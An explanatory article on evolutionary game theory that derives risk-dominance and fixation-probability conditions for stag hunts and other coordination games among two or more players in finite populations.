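# Risk dominance and group size in evolutionary games among many players

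## What is a coordination game among many players?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Evolutionary game theorists model a population whose members each follow a fixed behaviour rather than reason their way to a decision. They work out which behaviours spread when more successful members attract more imitators or leave more offspring.

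In some of these situations, the outcome depends on where the population starts. If nearly everyone drives on the left, driving on the left is the better choice, and the same holds for the right. This is a coordination game, in which the population can settle on either of two behaviours, and once it has settled, anyone who deviates alone does worse. Risk dominance is one criterion for predicting which behaviour will prevail. In its evolutionary version, a behaviour is risk-dominant if a single newcomer who follows it can take over a population that follows the other behaviour more easily than the reverse. Most textbook treatments cover only two players, but hunting parties, work crews and alliances usually have more members, and both the games and the criterion become more complicated with more than two players.

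### The stag hunt for two

The standard example comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau wrote that people hunting a deer together each understood that they had to keep faithfully to their posts. But if a hare passed within reach of one of them, that hunter would chase it without scruple and care very little that the others lost their prey.

In the two-player stag hunt, each hunter decides separately whether to hunt stag or hare. A hare hunter catches a hare whatever the other does. A stag hunter succeeds only if the other also hunts stag, and otherwise gets nothing. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) uses the usual scaling, in which a successful stag hunt gives each hunter a payoff of 1 and a hare is worth between 0 and 1. If a hare is worth 0.4, two stag hunters get 1 each, two hare hunters get 0.4 each, and a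 stag hunter paired with a hare hunter gets 0.

Each hunter does best by matching the other, so the game has two Nash equilibria in which both make the same choice. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, define a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player has a reason to change strategy alone. Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a boat, where each can row or not.

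### Payoffs for N players

Suppose N players play each round together, and each chooses one of two strategies, A or B. The game is symmetric, which means that a player's payoff depends on the player's own choice and on how many of the N-1 co-players chose A, but not on which ones. If k co-players chose A, a player of A receives a_k and a player of B receives b_k. These 2N payoffs, with k running from 0 to N-1, describe the whole game.

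Behaviour depends on the difference a_k - b_k, called the gain from switching, which is what a player gains by playing A instead of B when k co-players play A. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, show that much of what a population will do can be predicted from the signs of these N differences, taken in order of increasing k. In a coordination game, the first difference is negative and the last is positive, so a player whose co-players all play the other strategy would do better to switch. The differences in between can take any value.

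The all-or-nothing stag hunt is the plainest case. Let A stand for cooperating and B for defecting. A cooperator pays a cost c, and everyone receives a benefit v if all N players cooperate. If even one defects, nobody receives anything. The payoffs are therefore

a_k = -c for k < N-1, a_(N-1) = v - c, and b_k = 0 for every k.

A defector always gets 0, because the group falls short if anyone defects. With N = 2 this is the game of the two hunters with the hare's value subtracted from every payoff, so that value now appears as the cost c of passing up the hare. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change how the payoffs compare.

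Suppose that v is larger than c. If all players cooperate, each gets v - c, and a player who switches to defection drops to 0. If all defect, each gets 0, and a player who switches to cooperation drops to -c. Both uniform outcomes are therefore equilibria. A mix of cooperators and defectors is not an equilibrium, because each cooperator gets -c and could get 0 by defecting.

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, prove the same result for a wider class of games, in which a safe action pays a fixed amount and a risky action pays more (or at least no less) as more players take it. Suppose the players are split between the two actions. If the risky action pays less than the safe one, a player taking it would gain by switching; if it pays more, a player taking the safe action would gain by switching. So, ties aside, only the two outcomes in which everyone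 chooses the same action are equilibria. The class includes hunts that succeed more often with each extra hunter. It also includes the choice between taking one's produce to market and consuming it, where going to market is worthwhile only if enough trading partners turn up.

In the all-or-nothing game, every player gets v - c in the cooperative equilibrium and 0 in the other. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does, so universal cooperation is payoff-dominant when v is greater than c.

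### Neighbouring games

A coordination game is easy to confuse with the many-person prisoner's dilemma, since universal cooperation beats universal defection in both. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, describe the dilemma's usual form. Each cooperator contributes c to a common pot, a factor F multiplies the total, and all N players share it equally. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating gives up c and gets back Fc/N, so the gain from switching is Fc/N - c, whatever the others do. If F lies between 1 and N, this gain is negative, so no player has a reason to contribute, even though each would gain (F-1)c if everyone contributed and nothing if no one did.

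In another related game, the benefit appears once M of the N players cooperate, where M is smaller than N. The table shows the gain from switching in all three games for five players and a cost of 1.

| Game | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, v = 4 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +3 | All defect; all cooperate |
| Three of five required, v = 4 | -1 | -1 | +3 | -1 | -1 | All defect; exactly three cooperate |
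| Prisoner's dilemma, F = 3 | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.4 | All defect |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is never worthwhile, whatever a player believes about the others. In the all-or-nothing game, a player who is sure that the other four will cooperate does so too out of self-interest, so the only obstacle is doubt about the others, not the temptation to defect. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* draws a corresponding distinction in biology. Altruism, in which an individual lowers its own fitness to benefit others, is unstable because selection removes it. Behaviour that benefits all participants, but only if several of them adopt it, is stable once it is common, and the difficulty is how it becomes common in the first place.

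When the same players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, they can use strategies such as tit for tat, which answers a defection with a defection in the next round. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* points out that such strategies in effect turn the game into a stag hunt, where defection is the safe but inefficient choice.

The middle row of the table is a different kind of problem. When exactly three players contribute, each of them would lose 3 by withdrawing, while the other two already enjoy the benefit and would lose 1 by joining. This is an equilibrium, and there are ten like it, one for each way of choosing three contributors from five. Universal cooperation is not an equilibrium, because any single player can stop contributing without losing the benefit. Pacheco and colleagues' smallest example is a boat with three people, two of whom must row.

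Whether universal cooperation is an equilibrium depends on what contributors beyond the required number add. Pacheco and colleagues describe lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia, some of which drive prey towards others lying in wait. This takes at least three lionesses, and four do even better. In their model, the benefit keeps growing with each contributor past M, and if F exceeds N, an extra contribution repays its own cost. Universal cooperation is then an equilibrium again, even though fewer than N cooperators can produce a benefit.

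### A population that plays the game

So far the players have been a single group. Evolutionary models put the game inside a large population in which a share x plays A and the rest play B. Groups of N form at random, everyone collects the payoff from the group they land in, and the strategy with the higher average payoff gains ground. (The standard equation for this process is the replicator equation, in which x changes at the rate x(1-x) times the difference in average payoff.) Because groups form at random, the number of A players among someone's N-1 co-players follows the binomial distribution. The expected payoff of A is

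π_A(x) = Σ C(N-1, k) x^k (1-x)^(N-1-k) a_k,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to N-1 and C(N-1, k) counts the ways of picking k co-players out of N-1. The expected payoff of B is the same sum with b_k in place of a_k.

For the all-or-nothing game the sum collapses. A cooperator receives v only when all N-1 co-players cooperate, which happens with probability x^(N-1), and pays c in any case. Cooperators therefore expect v·x^(N-1) - c and defectors expect 0. The two are equal at

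x* = (c/v)^(1/(N-1)).

This share, x*, is the tipping point. The supplement by Pacheco and colleagues gives the same result in different notation, for the case of their model where the required number of cooperators equals the group size. Above x*, cooperators earn more than defectors, and their share grows until everyone cooperates. Below it, their share shrinks to zero. A population exactly at x* would stay there, but any small disturbance sends it toward one equilibrium or the other. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting shares that lead to it, and x* is the border between the two basins.

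In the five-player game from the table, with c = 1 and v = 4, the tipping point is the fourth root of one quarter, or about 0.71. If 60 per cent of the population cooperates, a cooperator's four co-players all cooperate with probability 0.6^4, or about 0.13. The expected benefit is then 0.52, which is less than the cost of 1, so cooperation declines even though most people were cooperating and everybody would have gained if the rest had joined in. At 80 per cent, the probability is 0.41 and the expected benefit is 1.64, so cooperation spreads. About 71 per cent of all possible starting shares of cooperators lead to universal defection, and the remaining 29 per cent lead to universal cooperation. In pairs, with the same cost and benefit, the tipping point would be 0.25.

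If three of the five suffice, the same calculation gives two interior equilibria instead of one. If fewer than about 29 per cent of the population cooperate at the start, cooperation dies out. If more do, the population settles into a stable mixture in which about 71 per cent cooperate, even when it starts with a higher share.

The stability of the uniform outcomes depends only on the first and last gains from switching, but the tipping point depends on all of them. For example, a three-player game with gains of -1, -1 and +3, which is the all-or-nothing game with v = 4, has a tipping point of 0.5. If the middle gain is +1 instead, so that a player with one cooperating partner already gains from cooperating, both uniform outcomes are as stable as before, but the tipping point falls to 0.25. *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2023) observes more generally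 that, in three-player stag hunts, payoffs in groups of mixed composition enlarge one basin at the expense of the other and leave the equilibria where they were. In a two-player game, a player has only one partner and so never faces a mix of cooperators and defectors, which is one reason why intuitions from that game do not always carry over.

*Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) reports that a two-strategy game among N players can have up to N-1 interior equilibria, compared with at most one for pairs. Under Peña and colleagues' sign rule, the number of interior equilibria cannot exceed the number of times the gains from switching change sign, and a single change from negative to positive guarantees exactly one tipping point. The all-or-nothing game has a single change for every group size. With four or more players, however, the gains in a coordination game may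 run negative, positive, negative, positive, and a stable mixture can then exist between the two uniform outcomes.

The formula for x* also assumes a very large population and groups that form at random, and both assumptions matter. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* includes a variant of the two-player stag hunt in which individuals always interact with the one they are competing against, and in this variant the basin of cooperation can vanish. Pacheco and colleagues find that when the population is no bigger than one group, cooperators always do worse than defectors, because everyone receives the same benefit but only cooperators contribute.

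### The selection problem

A coordination game thus has two stable outcomes, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which will occur. An outcome is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone, and both outcomes meet this condition. Game theorists have proposed many stricter tests, but van Damme and Carlsson note that both outcomes pass all the established ones, because a lone deviator is strictly worse off in each. The population model predicts which outcome will occur once the starting share is known, but it does not explain where that share comes from.

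Players may not choose an equilibrium even if it is better for all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining suggests that they would, because they know they would agree on the better outcome if they could talk, and so can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson are not persuaded, since this argument comes close to assuming that a group reasons as one person. Their counterexample is a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. The equilibrium in which both accept is better for both, but Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

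In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) named two criteria for choosing between equilibria. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that gives every player a higher payoff, and risk dominance selects the one that is less risky for players unsure of what the others will do. Where the two conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, although according to van Damme and Carlsson, they knew its justification was questionable.

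## How do invasion probabilities decide which strategy is risk-dominant?

The evolutionary version of risk dominance compares how likely each of two strategies is to invade the other in a finite population whose members copy one another and sometimes copy a less successful player. Unlike Harsanyi and Selten's criterion, it does not depend on what players believe about one another.

Comparing invasion probabilities requires a finite population. Under the replicator equation, which assumes an infinite population, a few newcomers always die out, so neither strategy can invade the other. In a finite population, a newcomer's strategy can spread past the tipping point by chance. This is rare, but it is usually more likely for one strategy than for the other.

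### Copying in a finite population

Take a population of Z individuals, i of whom play A while the other Z-i play B. With two players the game has only four payoffs, a_0, a_1, b_0 and b_1, where the subscript is 1 if the partner plays A and 0 if not. Everyone plays with everyone else and receives the average. Nobody plays against themselves, so an A player has i-1 A partners and a B player has i. The average payoffs are

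π_A(i) = [(i-1)·a_1 + (Z-i)·a_0] / (Z-1),

π_B(i) = [i·b_1 + (Z-i-1)·b_0] / (Z-1).

These payoffs influence who copies whom. In the pairwise comparison process, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed, a learner and a role model meet at random at each step. The learner adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(-β(π_model - π_learner))).

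This is the Fermi rule, named after a function from statistical mechanics. There β is the inverse of temperature, but here it is the selection intensity. At β = 0 the learner copies with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. If the role model earns 3 more than the learner, the probability is 57 per cent at β = 0.1 and 95 per cent at β = 1. If the role model earns 3 less, the probabilities are 43 and 5 per cent respectively.

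The comparison of invasion probabilities depends on individuals sometimes copying someone who does worse. In a coordination game where everyone else plays the same strategy, a newcomer with a different one earns less than the residents, except in some very small populations. The new strategy can therefore gain its first followers only if a resident copies the less successful newcomer. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) gives an example of an imitation rule under which nobody ever copies a less successful individual. Under that rule, both invasion probabilities would be zero, so comparing them could not show which strategy is risk-dominant.

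(The value of β means little without the payoff convention behind it. Traulsen and colleagues add up the payoffs from all Z-1 encounters instead of averaging them, which makes selection Z-1 times as strong for the same β.)

Biologists often use the Moran process instead. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random. A common choice for fitness is the linear function 1 - β + βπ, which requires β to be small enough to keep fitness positive. Another is exp(βπ), which is positive for any β. The formulas in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) show that the exponential version leads to the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi rule. With linear fitness, the two processes agree when selection is weak.

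### The chance that one mutant takes over

A mutant is an individual who plays a strategy that nobody else in the population plays, whether because of a genetic change, a mistake or an experiment. The mutant's strategy reaches fixation if it spreads to everyone.

Each step changes the number of A players by one at most. Let T_i^+ be the probability that it rises from i to i+1, and T_i^- the probability that it falls to i-1. For a rise, the learner must play B, the role model must play A, and the learner must copy. For a fall, the learner plays A and the role model B. The chance of such a meeting is the same in both cases, so it cancels from the ratio and only the copying probabilities remain:

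γ_i = T_i^- / T_i^+ = exp(-β[π_A(i) - π_B(i)]).

This backward-to-forward ratio is below 1 where A earns more than B and above 1 where A earns less.

Copying can't bring back a strategy that has disappeared, so without further mutations the population ends up all A or all B. Write φ_i for the probability that it ends as all A when it starts with i A players. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_Z = 1. In between, φ_i must equal the average of φ_(i-1), φ_i and φ_(i+1), weighted by the probabilities of moving down, staying put and moving up. Rearranging this gives

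φ_(i+1) - φ_i = γ_i · (φ_i - φ_(i-1)).

Each additional A player therefore raises the chance of success by γ_i times as much as the one before. The first increment is φ_1, the second is γ_1·φ_1, the third is γ_1·γ_2·φ_1, and so on. All Z increments together must add up to 1, because they lead from φ_0 to φ_Z. The fixation probability of a single A mutant is therefore

ρ_A = φ_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ γ_1·γ_2···γ_k),

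where the sum runs over k from 1 to Z-1. If payoffs have no effect, every γ_i is 1 and ρ_A is 1/Z. In that case every individual's strategy has the same chance of being the one that eventually takes over.

### The ratio of the two probabilities

The sum in this formula is awkward, but the comparison between the two strategies doesn't need it. A population with one B mutant contains Z-1 A players. The mutant succeeds with probability ρ_B = 1 - φ_(Z-1), which is the last of the Z increments, while ρ_A is the first. The last increment equals the first multiplied by all the ratios from γ_1 to γ_(Z-1). Under the Fermi rule each ratio is an exponential, so the product becomes a sum in the exponent:

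ρ_A / ρ_B = exp(β · Σ [π_A(i) - π_B(i)]),

with i running from 1 to Z-1. To find the risk-dominant strategy, one adds up A's payoff advantage over every mixed state of the population, counting each state once. If the total is positive, A is risk-dominant. The selection intensity makes the difference between the two probabilities larger or smaller, but it can't reverse it.

Inserting the payoffs and summing gives a total of one half of Z·a_0 + (Z-2)·a_1 - (Z-2)·b_0 - Z·b_1. So A is risk-dominant exactly when

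Z·a_0 + (Z-2)·a_1 > (Z-2)·b_0 + Z·b_1.

In a large population, the difference between Z and Z-2 is negligible, and the condition becomes

a_0 + a_1 > b_0 + b_1.

Half of each side is what a player would expect against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, so the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against such a partner. The condition also fixes the tipping point, which for two players is

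x* = (b_0 - a_0) / [(b_0 - a_0) + (a_1 - b_1)].

This is below one half exactly when a_0 + a_1 exceeds b_0 + b_1. In large populations playing in pairs, the strategy that invades more easily therefore also has the larger basin of attraction, which is how Traulsen and Hauert define risk dominance. This agreement may not hold in larger groups.

The exact condition differs from the large-population one in a way that works against payoff dominance. It can be rewritten as

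Z·(a_0 + a_1 - b_0 - b_1) > 2·(a_1 - b_0).

The right-hand side compares what everyone gets when all play A with what everyone gets when all play B. If A is payoff-dominant, the right-hand side is positive, and doing better than B against a partner who chooses by coin toss is not enough on its own to make A risk-dominant. This is because players can't partner with themselves, so each A player has one fewer A partner than each B player. The stag hunt used by Traulsen and colleagues, with a_1 = 4, a_0 = 1, b_1 = 3 and b_0 = 2, is a tie under the large-population rule. In their population of 20, the left side of the exact condition is 92 and the right side is 96, so hare is risk-dominant.

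*Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2010) reports that the exact condition holds for a wide range of processes under weak selection, and for some processes at any intensity of selection. It also mentions a variant of the Moran process for which the condition differs slightly when selection is not weak. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models competitors racing to develop AI, defines risk dominance by the same comparison of invasion probabilities and uses the large-population condition.

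### How much time the population spends at each equilibrium

Fixation probabilities describe a single attempt at invasion. Using them to predict the long run requires a model in which mutants keep arriving. If mutations are frequent, a second mutant may appear while the first one's strategy is still spreading, and the population may be mixed most of the time. The calculation is much simpler in the small-mutation limit, where mutations are so rare that each new strategy takes over or vanishes before the next mutant arrives.

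In *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved that in this limit, for any number of strategies, the population spends almost all its time in uniform states, and its long-run behavior depends only on the jumps between them. The probability of a jump from all B to all A is the probability that an A mutant appears, multiplied by the probability ρ_A that A then takes over.

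With two strategies and equal mutation rates in both directions, the result takes one line. Let s be the long-run share of time that the population spends at all A. Jumps away from all A happen at a rate proportional to s·ρ_B, and jumps towards it at a rate proportional to (1-s)·ρ_A. In the long run the two must balance, which gives

s = ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B).

The population therefore spends more than half its time at the risk-dominant strategy, though it keeps visiting the other one.

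In one example of a stag hunt, a stag hunter gets 4 with a partner and 0 alone, while a hare hunter always gets 3. With A standing for stag, a_1 = 4, a_0 = 0 and b_1 = b_0 = 3. In a population of 20 with β = 0.1, the total payoff advantage of stag over the 19 mixed states is half of 0 + 72 - 54 - 60, or -21. The ratio ρ_A/ρ_B is then exp(-2.1), or about 0.12, so the population hunts stag about 11 per cent of the time and hare the other 89 per cent, although everyone gets more when all hunt stag.

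The full formula gives a probability of about 0.8 per cent that a lone stag hunter takes over a population of hare hunters, and about 6.5 per cent that a lone hare hunter takes over a population of stag hunters. On average, about 126 stag-hunting mutants fail before one takes over a hare-hunting population, while roughly the fifteenth or sixteenth hare hunter takes over a stag-hunting population.

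A higher selection intensity increases the imbalance. At β = 1 the ratio is exp(-21), less than one in a billion, and stag hunting almost disappears in the long run. At β = 0 the population would spend half its time at each equilibrium. The 11 per cent figure therefore depends on β and the population size, but the ranking of the two strategies is the same for every positive β.

Stag's 11 per cent share also depends on mutations being equally likely in both directions. If hare hunters tried stag ten times as often as stag hunters tried hare, the share would rise to about 55 per cent, although hare would still be risk-dominant. Fudenberg and Imhof point out this dependence, which is absent from the earlier model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob as long as the ratio of the mutation rates stays within fixed bounds. In one of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples, with three strategies and ten individuals,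 the population spends 6 per cent of its time at the second strategy. If players of that strategy become a hundred times less likely to mutate, this rises to 87 per cent. With 50 individuals the same change hardly matters, because another strategy holds more than 91 per cent either way.

The larger the population, the rarer mutations must be. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies the same two-state calculation to a population of selfish players and enforcers, and finds that the share of time spent in mixed states is on the order of Z² times the mutation rate, where Z is the population size. By that measure, a population ten times as large needs mutations a hundred times as rare for the approximation to be equally good.

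### Beating the other strategy and beating chance

A is risk-dominant if ρ_A exceeds ρ_B. This differs from selection favouring A replacing B, which in the usual terminology means that ρ_A exceeds 1/Z, the fixation probability of a mutant whose payoffs have no effect. A strategy can be risk-dominant even if selection does not favour it replacing the other.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, worked out when a mutant does better than chance under weak selection. Their condition is

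(2Z-1)·a_0 + (Z-2)·a_1 > (2Z-4)·b_0 + (Z+1)·b_1,

which for a large population becomes 2·a_0 + a_1 > 2·b_0 + b_1. In a coordination game, this is the same as requiring the tipping point x* to lie below one third. The result is known as the one-third law.

The fixation formula shows where the third comes from. If β is very small, exp(-βy) is close to 1 - βy, and the formula becomes approximately

ρ_A ≈ 1 / (Z - β · Σ (Z-i)·[π_A(i) - π_B(i)]).

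The payoff advantage in state i now has a weight of Z-i, because γ_i appears in that many of the products, so the advantage matters most when A is rare and very little when A has almost taken over. In a large population, the average share of A players under these weights is one third. Since the payoff advantage in a two-player game is linear in the share of A players, A is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant if it earns more than B at that share. Traulsen and Hauert explain this intuitively by noting that an invader on the way to fixation meets its own type in about a third of its interactions.

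For a B mutant, state i has weight i instead of Z-i. Subtracting one fixation probability from the other adds these two weights, which sum to Z for every state. The comparison between the two strategies therefore weights all mixed states equally and puts the boundary at one half.

Between one third and two thirds, both mutants are less likely to take over than they would be by chance. The table shows this for the stag hunt above, with different values for the hare. β is 0.1 and the population still has 20 members, so a mutant unaffected by payoffs would take over with a probability of 5 per cent.

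| Value of a hare | Tipping point | Stag mutant takes over | Hare mutant takes over | Share of time at stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 85% |
| 1.6 | 0.40 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 64% |
| 2.4 | 0.60 | 1.6% | 4.1% | 28% |
| 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.8% | 6.5% | 11% |

When a hare is worth 1.6, stag is risk-dominant and the population hunts stag nearly two thirds of the time. Yet selection opposes stag hunters invading a population of hare hunters, and it opposes hare hunters invading a population of stag hunters even more strongly. Saying that selection "favours" stag is therefore ambiguous unless the comparison is specified.

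To study how reciprocity could begin among defectors, Nowak and colleagues let tit for tat compete with a strategy that always defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. The game is a coordination game if it lasts more than two rounds on average. In a large population, tit for tat is risk-dominant above 2.5 rounds, by the condition derived earlier, and under weak selection a single tit-for-tat player is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over above 3 rounds. This second threshold is higher in small populations, at 6.75 rounds with four individuals and 10.5 with three, because a player who helps a partner in a tiny population helps a large share of its competitors.

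Nowak and colleagues also used the comparison with chance to define evolutionary stability for finite populations. A resident strategy is stable if a lone mutant has lower fitness than the residents and takes over with probability below 1/Z. In one of their coordination games, only B is stable in populations of up to 12, both strategies are stable from 13 to 52, and only A is stable from 53 upwards. Under the traditional definition for infinite populations, both are stable.

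The one-third law holds under narrower conditions than the criterion for risk dominance. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* points out that the law requires selection to become weak first and the population to become large second. Nowak and colleagues note that if β stays fixed while the population grows, the fixation probability of a mutant at a strict disadvantage when rare falls to zero. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* finds that results for weak selection in finite populations do not generally hold for stronger selection.

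In the first row of the table, a hare is worth 1 and the tipping point is 0.25. At β = 0.1, a stag mutant is slightly more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, as the law predicts. At β = 1, its chance drops to about 1 per cent, well below the neutral 5 per cent, because the early losses weigh much more heavily. A hare mutant's chance drops far more steeply, so stag remains risk-dominant, and the ratio of stag's chance to hare's rises from about 5 to about 24 million.

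## What does the condition become when groups have more than two members?

The formula for the ratio of the two invasion probabilities, ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(β · Σ[π_A(i) - π_B(i)]), holds for any number of players because its derivation uses the average payoffs of A and B in each state of the population, regardless of how those averages arise. Extending the criterion to larger groups therefore only requires calculating the average payoffs in groups of N and summing the difference between them over the mixed states.

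### Groups drawn from a finite population

In an infinite population, the number of A players among someone's co-players follows the binomial distribution. In a population of Z, nobody can fill two places in the same group, so each person who joins changes the odds for the next place. An A player draws N-1 co-players from i-1 A players and Z-i B players, and a B player draws them from i A players and Z-i-1 B players. The number of A co-players then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013), in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, write the average payoffs as

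π_A(i) = Σ C(i-1, k)·C(Z-i, N-1-k)·a_k / C(Z-1, N-1),

π_B(i) = Σ C(i, k)·C(Z-i-1, N-1-k)·b_k / C(Z-1, N-1),

with k running from 0 to N-1. These are averages over all the groups an individual could be in, as if everyone played many rounds before anyone copied anyone else.

The ratio formula requires summing these payoffs over the states of the population. As an example, the table gives the probability that an A player has zero, one or two A co-players in a population of six that plays in groups of three.

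| A players in the population | No A co-players | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The probabilities differ within every row, but each column adds up to 2, which is Z/N.

A counting argument shows that this is true in general. There are C(Z, N) ways to choose N places from a row of Z. For a given k, each choice contains exactly one chosen place with exactly k other chosen places to its left. If this is place i, there are C(i-1, k) ways to choose the places on its left and C(Z-i, N-1-k) ways to choose those on its right. The product of the two is the coefficient of a_k in the formula for π_A(i), before the division by C(Z-1, N-1). Summing this product over all i counts each choice once, so the total is C(Z, N) for every k. Dividing it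 by C(Z-1, N-1) leaves Z/N.

The ratio formula covers only the mixed states, so the state in which everyone plays A has to come out of the sum. In that state, an A player gets a_(N-1). The A payoffs over the mixed states therefore add up to (Z/N)·Σa_k - a_(N-1). By the same argument, the B payoffs add up to (Z/N)·Σb_k - b_0. The difference between the two is A's total payoff advantage:

Σ [π_A(i) - π_B(i)] = (Z/N)·Σ(a_k - b_k) - (a_(N-1) - b_0).

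A is risk-dominant exactly when this is positive, which means

Z·Σ(a_k - b_k) > N·(a_(N-1) - b_0).

Gokhale and Traulsen published this condition in 2010. For N = 2 it is the exact two-player condition. As the population grows, the right-hand side becomes negligible compared with the left, and the condition reduces to

Σa_k > Σb_k,

a result that Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, credit to Kurokawa and Ihara (2009).

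### What the rule measures

To apply the large-population rule, one works out the gain from switching to A when none of the co-players play A, when one does, and so on up to N-1, and takes the plain average of these N numbers. If the average is positive, A is risk-dominant. All N cases count equally, however rarely some of them may occur in a particular population. (If each co-player chose by tossing a coin, the five cases in a five-player game would instead have weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.)

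Chalub and Souza derive the same rule from a continuous approximation. In a large population, A's payoff advantage can be plotted as a curve against the share x of A players, and A is risk-dominant if the area above zero exceeds the area below. In the formula for this curve, each gain a_k - b_k is multiplied by C(N-1, k)·x^k·(1-x)^(N-1-k), and the area under that factor between x = 0 and x = 1 is 1/N for every k.

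In the all-or-nothing game for five players, a cooperator pays c, and everyone receives v if all five cooperate. Switching to cooperation changes a player's payoff by -c if zero, one, two or three of the others cooperate, and by v - c if all four do. These five changes add up to v - 5c, so cooperation is risk-dominant in a large population if v exceeds 5c. When v lies between c and 5c, universal cooperation is an equilibrium and gives everyone a higher payoff than universal defection, but defectors invade cooperators more easily than cooperators invade defectors.

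With five players and v equal to 8c, the payoff advantage of cooperation is 8c·x^4 - c. The average gain is 0.6c, so cooperation is risk-dominant. But it has the smaller basin of attraction, because the tipping point is the fourth root of one eighth, or about 0.59. This combination cannot occur in large populations that play in pairs, where the payoff advantage is a straight line and the point where it crosses zero determines which of the two areas between the line and zero is larger. With five players, the advantage follows a curve, so cooperators are never more than c behind defectors below the tipping point, while their lead grows to 7c above it. The basin of attraction depends only on how many shares favour each strategy, whereas the invasion criterion also depends on the size of the advantage at each share.

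The exact condition also requires a minimum population size. At v = 8c, the gains sum to 3c and the difference between the two uniform outcomes is 7c, so cooperation is risk-dominant only if 3Z exceeds 35, which requires at least 12 individuals. In a population of ten, defection is risk-dominant. As with pairs, an A player has one fewer A player to draw co-players from than a B player does, and this matters more when a group makes up a larger part of the population.

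The equal weights also depend on groups forming at random from the whole population. For three-player games on networks, *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* derives a condition with unequal weights, which become more equal as individuals have more neighbours.

### Why the intensity of selection drops out

As in the two-player case, β affects how far apart the two invasion probabilities are but not which is larger, so the N-player condition applies at every positive β under the Fermi rule. It also applies to the Moran process with fitness exp(βπ), because dividing one exponential fitness by the other gives the same ratio of backward to forward step probabilities.

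If fitness is the linear function 1 - β + βπ, the ratio of backward to forward steps is

(1 - β + βπ_B) / (1 - β + βπ_A).

When β is small, this ratio is approximately 1 - β(π_A - π_B), and the sum rule applies. When β is large, the result also depends on how large the payoffs are, because the same payoff difference changes the ratio more when both payoffs are low.

In the five-player game with c = 1 and v = 8, the size of a fixed background payoff given to everyone can determine which strategy is risk-dominant. Suppose fitness equals payoff, which is the linear function at β = 1, and the background payoff is large enough that nobody's fitness is negative. In a large population, the invasion probabilities can be compared by averaging the logarithm of the cooperators' fitness divided by the defectors' over all shares of cooperators. With a background payoff of 10, the average is about 0.04,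 and cooperation is risk-dominant. With a background payoff of 1.1, it is about -0.53, and defection is risk-dominant, although every gain from switching is the same in both cases. Chalub and Souza also find that adding a constant to every payoff can change the pattern of fixation dramatically when selection is not weak.

### When a mutant does better than chance

The derivation of the one-third law gave the payoff advantage in state i a weight of Z-i, and the same weights apply in larger groups. In a large population under weak selection, an A mutant is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral one if

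Σ (N-k)·(a_k - b_k) > 0.

The factor N-k comes from the continuous version of the sum, in which the weight is 1-x. The area under C(N-1, k)·x^k·(1-x)^(N-k) is (N-k)/[N(N+1)], which falls as k rises. (Chalub and Souza's proposition on this rule has the inequality the wrong way round, but their proof gives the version above.) Gokhale and Traulsen's exact condition for finite populations is

Σ [Z(N-k) - k - 1]·a_k > (Z+1)·Σ(N-k)·b_k - N(N+1)·b_0.

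In a five-player game, the large-population weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so an A player's result in a group of B players counts five times as much as its result in a group of A players. This is because a mutant's strategy must pass through the states where A is rare before it can reach any others. In those states, most A players have few or no A co-players, so the gains at small k determine whether the strategy spreads further. A large gain at k = N-1 helps only in the few cases where A has already spread through most of the population.

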